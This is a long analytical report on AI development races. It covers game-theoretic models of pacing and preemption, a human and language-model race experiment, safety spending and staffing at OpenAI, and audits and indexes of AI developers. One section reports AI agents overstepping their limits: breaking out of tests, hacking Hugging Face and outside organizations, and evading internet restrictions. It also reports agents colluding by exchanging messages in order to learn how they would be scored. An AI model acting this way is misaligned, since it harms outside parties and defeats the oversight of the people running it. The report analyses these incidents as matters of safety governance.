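Pacing also becomes harder once AI is far ahead of safety research. In the same example, with a hazard of 8% a year and a discount rate of 15%, two equally advanced firms would stop and wait if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, both would keep racing even though AI was no more dangerous, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain from the eventual safety. If firms put off an agreement until the danger is obvious, neither may still want it.

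Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If the firms disagreed about it, restraint could break down, as in Polborn's model. For example, if one firm estimated the hazard at 12% a year and the other at 2%, the second would want to race whatever the first did.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each new system stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A firm can therefore race in secret until it deploys the first system it developed by racing. Its rival then starts racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead.

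The longer systems stay hidden, the more a firm can gain by cheating. The table applies the model to the invented example above, with a discount rate of 15%.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest hidden period at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **5.2% a year** | about 5 months |
| **5.5% a year** | about 1 year |
| **8% a year** | about 8 years |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Pacing fails if the danger is below 5%, even if the firms can see everything, but it can continue despite any delay if the danger is above 10%, because neither firm wants to be ahead of the safety threshold. If all the rates in the example were five times as high, the periods in the table would be a fifth as long, and a few months of secrecy could prevent pacing.

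Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by tracking a company's internal progress before it releases anything. In their model, this helps because the rival learns about cheating sooner. So the evaluator would have to report to rivals, or to a regulator able to act for them, and not only to the company's own board.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Its model has two players, such as the United States and China, that are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p, its AGI is safe and it wins a prize V, while the other player gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The payoffs are:

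- Deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both payoffs, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. A player does better by going first whenever pV is greater than I.

In an invented example, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the prize for deploying it first is worth 100. Deployment reduces the deployer's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe reduces both players' payoffs by 200. Deploying first is then worth −60 and letting the rival go first is worth −100. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the payoffs become −960 and −1,000. Going first is better by 40 in both cases, although each player would much prefer the payoff of 0 they would get if nobody deployed AGI. Such cases make up the "suicide region", which covers a wider range of prizes as the catastrophe gets worse.

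The paper concludes that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that made people fear a larger one, wouldn't slow the race by itself. This holds if the disaster only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But the players' decisions also depend on how likely they think AGI is to be safe. In the example, if a warning shot convinced both players that this chance was below 10%, the prize would no longer justify the cost of deployment and neither would want to go first.

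A larger potential catastrophe makes the race worse if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. Going first is then better by 70 if a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and by 250 if it means a loss of 2,000, so the more such a developer fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Both rivals can reason this way, though at most one can be right that it is more careful.

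### The assumption that divides the models

The bleak result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy AGI anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Waiting then gives up the prize without reducing the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can hold back, so restraint can prevent a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges this difference when it discusses Abraham and colleagues' model. It describes their analysis as applying before a race begins, and its own as applying once the rival is already accelerating.

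A little doubt about the rival is enough to bring the size of the catastrophe back into the decision. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys AGI if the first player waits. If nobody deploys, both get 0. Deploying is then better only when

q > 1 − (pV − I)/((1 − p)D).

In the example, when the loss from a catastrophe is 200, a player should deploy only if its rival is more than 60% likely to deploy anyway. When the loss is 2,000, the threshold rises to 96%. A worse catastrophe therefore favors restraint, unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

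The models also differ in how much danger one player can remove by holding back. In the preemption model, one player can remove none. In Gan's model, one of three companies can directly remove up to a third. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader at the safety threshold can prevent all of the danger, but only until its rival catches up. With leads of a few weeks, as among the American companies in late 2026, that protection would soon end. A single company's position is therefore closer to the first two models, while a government that can slow all its companies at once has more to gain from restraint.

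### Monitoring, publication and common limits

Monitoring can support restraint if it shows early that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace, but it could be dangerous late in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system first. The paper suggests combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example that sets the loss from a catastrophe at 200, the winner would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two players combined only if the loser received about 48% of the prize. Few companies would offer a rival that much, and a state that wants military dominance can't easily share it.

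Checking how much a company spends on safety is not enough, because it can spend more on safety and still gain by going faster. Monitors would also need to see how capable its internal models are and how much computing power it uses to improve them.

Gan finds that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so speed wouldn't help it win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would face the full danger its work added.

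Gan's result holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A delay of a few months would give the discoverer a head start, and companies would have reason to keep their best ideas private. Foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published. Gan also considers only the danger of misaligned AI acting against its developers, and leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm. These are strong reasons not to treat open publication as a substitute for limiting the speed of development.

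The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower version. Companies would have to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would be paying for research it had to share with competitors. However, companies might avoid using their most advanced methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the requirement if it works.

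Companies would also have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. That would leave 5% for capability research, though the group assumes that discoveries from safety work might help capability as much as another 5% of computing power would. In Gan's scenario, a shared limit of 5% on capability research lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, and a limit of 10% lowers it to 52%. Those figures assume that only 5% of computing power goes to safety, so the proposal might lower the risk further.

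A fixed limit would add much of the extra time early in the takeoff, when AI is less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed takeoff takes about 15 months to get halfway, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A limit that tightened as AI became more capable would add more of the time later, when the danger is greater. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit each company's estimated risk instead of its computing power. Limiting risk would also reward safer designs, but limits on computing power, though cruder, are harder to abuse. The project warns that if risk were limited, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

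American limits alone could delay advanced AI for only a limited time. The group estimates that if the United States stopped, China would catch up in about a year, which is longer than its current lag of four to eight months because Chinese companies rely partly on American models and discoveries. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that can delay AI by no more than 12 months still leaves a 47% risk, compared with 6% when the length of the delay isn't capped. Most of the benefit therefore requires an agreement that includes China.

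The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could delay advanced AI by years or even decades. But the delay would also build up an overhang of unused potential for progress, so AI capabilities could advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. To discourage a collapse, the group has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if that happens.

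## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

The models in the last two sections assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. Real people may not, and companies also have to satisfy investors, customers and their own staff.

In earlier experiments on contests, people often took bigger risks when this improved their standing, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han review that work in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) and add their own experiment. Their experiment resembles a theoretical model that Han and colleagues published in 2019, in which careless developers move faster but risk a setback.

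### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

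Unsafe also earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The loser did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% cap faced a 20% risk.

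A careless winner could therefore lose their own points but couldn't harm their rival, whereas a real loss of control over AI could harm everyone. The game is closer to a race in which a faulty product ruins only the company that made it. These percentages are part of the game's rules and don't measure real risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data did not support them. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but from the second round on, players chose it about 56% of the time under both. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe, but it did not.

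The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the first results. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players under the 10% cap came from South Africa, compared with 23% under the 60% cap. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the caps was no longer statistically significant.

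The game's payoffs may partly explain why players responded so weakly to the cap. A player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, the harshest, that one choice carried a 10% risk of a setback but would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. This doesn't explain why players chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds.

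### What players did after a rival hurried

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after their data didn't support their main hypotheses. They hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so the findings are exploratory and more likely to be due to chance.

Their main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one (regression coefficient 0.640; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio about 1.3 to 2.8). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

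The evidence is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers registered in advance, where the odds ratio is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That regression allows for some pairs being hastier than others throughout the race. This matters because a hasty player may provoke a rival into hurrying, so that the rival's last move partly reflects the player's own habits. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the 1.9 figure as the effect of one move on the next.

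The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. When players had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. A simpler regression that averages over all situations suggests that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

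Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize. The experiment can therefore suggest how people respond to a rival's actions, but it can't show whether having a rival makes them less careful. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to play alone, or for a prize that didn't depend on finishing first.

### The same game with language models

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how language models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds of two-player races.

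| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **Humans** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

The players reached their averages in very different ways. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, a response to risk that the human players didn't show. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but more than half of its races fitted none of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified. The human players showed all eleven patterns.

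These rates are a poor measure of how careful each model is. Adding a sentence that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Humans' measured willingness to take risks, by contrast, had almost no connection with their choices.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

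In races with three players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time, compared with 27% with four players and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time in these races. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added, but adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results can't show whether more competitors alone make a race more dangerous.

### Testing time

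If competition makes companies less careful, they might spend less time testing each model before release, but they don't routinely publish how long they tested. The person who recalled having two weeks to ship ChatGPT was describing a product deadline, and it's unclear from the account how much safety testing OpenAI would otherwise have done.

The pace of releases is a poor measure of how thoroughly a company tests its models. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, but it could have tested several of them at once, and a small update may need less testing than a new model.

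Even a long test before release would miss dangers that arise earlier. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid less attention to what happens during development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any major training run that it expects to make a model substantially more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. To judge whether a company is hurrying, outsiders would therefore need to know how long it spends on checks before and during training, as well as before release.

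### Computing power for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reports that the company never fulfilled the pledge. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account.

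Leike's complaint fits the view that commercial pressure displaces safety work. But Fortune's sources also said that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman in November 2023. The team may have lost computing power partly because Sutskever, one of its leaders, had fallen out with the chief executive, which could have happened at a company with no competitors.

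The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If a company's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Three years later, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began running a new system to monitor its riskiest work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. This 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would take another 6%.

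OpenAI also moved other resources toward safety in August 2026, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It did so while the race with Anthropic and Google was very close, so strong competition doesn't always prevent a company from devoting more resources to safety. But it took a public failure to prompt the change, and the company might have acted sooner with less competition.

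### Safety staff

Most of the public evidence about staff is about people leaving OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) links several departures to the company's decision to concentrate on ChatGPT, including those of Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, and Andrea Vallone, who worked on policy for how models behave. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged its safety and research work.

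In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI presented the reorganization as "streamlining" before a stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. But the company denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

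Departures and new reporting lines don't show how many people work on safety or how much influence they have. Safety specialists placed in research teams might catch problems earlier than a separate team would, but they might also find it harder to object when their own manager wants to finish a model.

It is just as hard to tell how much of the reorganization was due to rivals. OpenAI had reason to worry about Anthropic, whose annual revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $40 billion by August. But a company about to sell shares would want to cut costs and concentrate on its best-selling product even if it had no rivals.

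Nearly all of this evidence is about OpenAI. The company could have an unusually poor record, or it could have more former employees who talk to reporters. Either way, one company's history can't show how safety spending varies with competition.

### How much spending the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a society should spend to reduce this risk if it cares only about people alive today. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

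In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, a risk that people face once, at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. He then runs 10 million simulations in which the risk ranges from zero to 2% and the other assumptions vary too. The best level averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. These numbers illustrate the model and don't measure real risk.

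In about 65% of the simulations, the best level of safety spending is at least 1% of GDP. For the United States, 1% is roughly $290 billion a year, more than three times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the figures above. This is a target for society as a whole, and governments would have to provide much of the money.

The 15.8% figure, however, seems too high on the paper's own assumptions. Jones values the removable part of the risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption and spending in ten-year periods. With consistent units, the main case would justify no spending, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth,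 and the best level of spending would be around 8% of GDP a year. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a risk well above the 1% in Jones's main case, and many AI researchers do put the risk above 1%.

Even if AI companies spend less on safety than society should want, that wouldn't show that racing is to blame. A company bears only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so even one with no rivals would tend to spend too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives two further reasons for low spending. First, safety research is expensive up front and much of the benefit goes to other companies that can use the results, which would discourage spending even if nobody cared about finishing first. Second, the paper suggests that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, so he has an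 interest in finding problems that insurance could correct, but these explanations are plausible.

### AI agents that exceeded their permissions

Several AI agents did things in 2026 that their developers hadn't authorized. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. If racing makes developers careless, one might expect failures like these.

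The public explanations so far are mostly technical. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined the Hugging Face attack. Its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

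OpenAI also seems to have underestimated its agents. According to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman said he was surprised by the attack, in which the agents found one another and worked together. He said the company's reaction was, "Okay, we're in a different league now."

Haste could have contributed to any of these failures, though none of the explanations includes it. A test can be misconfigured through an ordinary mistake or because a manager skipped a review to save a week. A company might underestimate its agents because their behavior was unpredictable or because its researchers had too little time to study them. Companies also have a reason to emphasize technical faults, which are easier to fix and less embarrassing than a decision to take a risk.

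When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence, as The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. His experience at both companies gives his opinion some weight, but he was criticizing the race in general and didn't identify a shortcut that led to any of these incidents.

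To connect an incident with haste, an investigator would need to know who checked the test's settings, whether the company shortened or skipped that check, whether anyone warned of the problem, and what deadline the team was working toward. A deadline that the company brought forward after a rival's release would be much better evidence of competitive pressure than one it set months earlier.

### How to tell whether competition was the cause

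The incidents happened while the leading companies were only weeks apart, but other things changed at the same time. Models became better at hacking, and companies ran more of them for longer with less supervision. After the Hugging Face attack, companies also had more reason to look for similar cases and disclose them. Any of these changes could have increased the number of known incidents even if competition had stayed the same.

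Suppose a company has one incident in a month when its agents run for 10 million hours, and four in a later month when they run for 40 million hours. Incidents have quadrupled, but the rate per hour is the same. A comparison would also have to adjust for capability, since a weak agent may try to escape and fail without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in August doesn't isolate the effect of a slower pace either. The Next Web reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems, so if incidents became rarer afterward, the better safeguards might be the reason.

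A surprise release by a rival would be a better test of whether competition shortens testing, because it increases the pressure on some companies without changing their models. Suppose two companies each plan to test their next model for eight weeks. A third company unexpectedly releases a product that competes with the first company's model but not with the second's. If the first company cuts its testing to five weeks and the second to seven, competition probably accounts for about two of the three weeks the first company cut. Researchers would need many such cases, since a single company might cut a test short for other reasons.

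They would then have to check whether models with shorter tests caused more incidents than equally capable models with longer ones. Companies already hold most of the necessary records, including planned test dates, the hours their agents have run and the problems their monitoring has caught. Embedded evaluators could collect these records from several companies and compare them without publishing the details of unreleased models.

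## How observers assess developers' stated aims

Companies hold most of the records that would show how careful they are, so outsiders have to judge them largely by what they say, what they publish and what visibly goes wrong. Several groups now grade or audit AI developers, and their verdicts can seem to conflict because the groups assess different things.

### Four questions about a stated aim

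Someone who asks whether a developer really means to build safe AI could be asking any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can help answer it |
|---|---|
| **Is the aim sincere?** | Choices that cost the developer something, internal documents, accounts from staff |
| **Did the developer keep its commitments?** | The exact wording of each promise and records of what the developer did |
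| **Would keeping them be enough?** | Research on whether the safeguards work, and a standard for how much risk is acceptable |
| **Is its overall effect good?** | The reactions of rivals and governments, and an estimate of what would have happened without the developer |

A company can keep its safety commitments and still fail to reduce risk. Suppose it promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and keeps that promise. If it releases each model regardless of the results, the commitment protects nobody, though its leaders might sincerely believe that testing makes the world safer. Even if its safeguards were excellent, the company could do harm overall by pushing careless rivals to move faster.

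A broken promise doesn't prove that a developer was insincere, since the developer may have intended to keep it and later given in to pressure. An insincere developer can also keep every promise by promising only what it already planned to do. An auditor who finds that a developer kept all its promises should therefore check how demanding they were.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and isn't bound by. A costly signal is an action that requires a large enough sacrifice that an insincere party would be less willing to take it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes events that illustrate both.

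In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three set similar conditions, requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and in a way that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

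These statements are cheap talk because developers give up nothing by making them unless an unlikely condition is met. They may still be sincere, since a developer in an assurance game would want this kind of joint pause. But a developer that planned to race would have reason to say the same thing, because it does better if its rivals hold back. The statements therefore do little to help outsiders tell the two kinds of developer apart.

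Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions is an example of a costly signal. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

How much observers can learn from such a sacrifice depends on what the company gets in return. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million to a company that cares only about revenue, but $40 million to one that dislikes what the customer would do with its AI. If refusing the contract wins either company $70 million worth of trust from customers and recruits, only the company with the objection gains by refusing. If that trust is worth $150 million, both gain, and observers can't tell from a refusal which kind of company made it.

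A costly signal is also evidence only of the aim the company made a sacrifice for. Anthropic's refusal showed that it cared about two military uses. The Future of Life Institute notes that reporters later asked Dario Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's AI in an attack on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines because a person made the final decision. The refusal is even weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier to avoid losing control of its AI.

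### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It has published four editions of its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
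- **Current harms** (9) covers models' scores on safety tests, real incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI as capable as people or more so.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers openness about models and incidents, and positions on legislation.

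The reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1, and a plus or minus changes the score by about a third of a point.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
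| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic's overall grade is a C+, but its grades vary widely between domains. It got a B+ (3.3 points) for information sharing, a B (3.0) for governance, a B− (2.7) for both current harms and safety frameworks, a C+ (2.3) for risk assessment and a D+ (1.3) for existential safety. Those points average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averages exact scores and rounds down when it turns them into letters. The overall score, for example, is closer to a B− than to the C+ it was given.

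The D+ has little effect on the total because existential safety is only one of six domains. Anthropic's grades in the other five average 2.8. With an F in existential safety, its overall average would still be 2.33, a C+. If the D+ counted for half the total, the average would be 2.05, a C. The last column of the table is therefore the best place to start for a reader worried mainly about loss of control.

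For that column, the reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that might exceed human abilities. Those three did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The overall score also combines measures of different things. Existential safety mostly covers whether a developer's efforts would be enough, while information sharing covers what it discloses. A developer could raise its overall score by publishing more documents without becoming any less likely to lose control of its AI.

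### The reviewers' views and the missing answers

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him asking companies to prove that they can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He says they admit instead that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

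A panel with such standards will give low grades, so a reader who thinks the danger is small could reasonably ignore the Ds and Fs. The ranking is harder to dismiss, since strict reviewers have no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to Mistral. However, two of the 37 indicators favor companies that cooperate with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

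The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have raised their scores by giving reviewers more to credit. xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers also found serious faults in its testing, so not answering probably doesn't fully explain the fall.

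The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure. For instance, it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely publish it. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers agreed. A C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+, or that one reviewer gave a B+ and another a D+.

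Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open-weight models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself, and that open models are a check on that risk. The objection that the index penalizes open-weight models is fair for some indicators, since a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral hadn't done.

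### Checking promises one at a time

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

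The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

A missing point means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Scores for protecting model weights were among the lowest, and Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The paper gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another, which would exactly account for the difference.

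Vague promises, such as the companies' pledge to empower their trust and safety teams, were hard to score. The researchers gave a point if a company named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned that point. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

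Some points were also too easy to get. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full credit because they made no such models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Wang and colleagues report how often their raters agreed. Two of them scored every company on every indicator and gave the same score in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%). Since companies earned about half the available points, two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so the raters' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They resolved their disagreements by discussion. They had disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while OpenAI and Anthropic finished only one indicator apart, so the audit can distinguish OpenAI from Apple but not from Anthropic.

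Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the researchers didn't always accept them. Meta said it had shared information about risks by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public documents. Salesforce cited a program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't say that the program covered its AI.

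The audit also can't show that the promises changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Rating safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in managing AI risk, rates companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that part of its index, but its own reviewers did the grading. They considered four things:

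- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks for dangers systematically, for instance by having people try to misuse its models.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it turns the level of risk it will accept into measurable thresholds that trigger a response.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it specifies safeguards and keeps monitoring them.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, and who checks them.

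The wording of a threshold determines whether anyone could show that a company had crossed it. A company whose policy requires stronger safeguards once a model "significantly helps" with building a weapon can argue about what is significant. If the policy instead requires them once novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices without it, an outsider with the test results could check whether the threshold had been crossed. The reviewers found that companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative.

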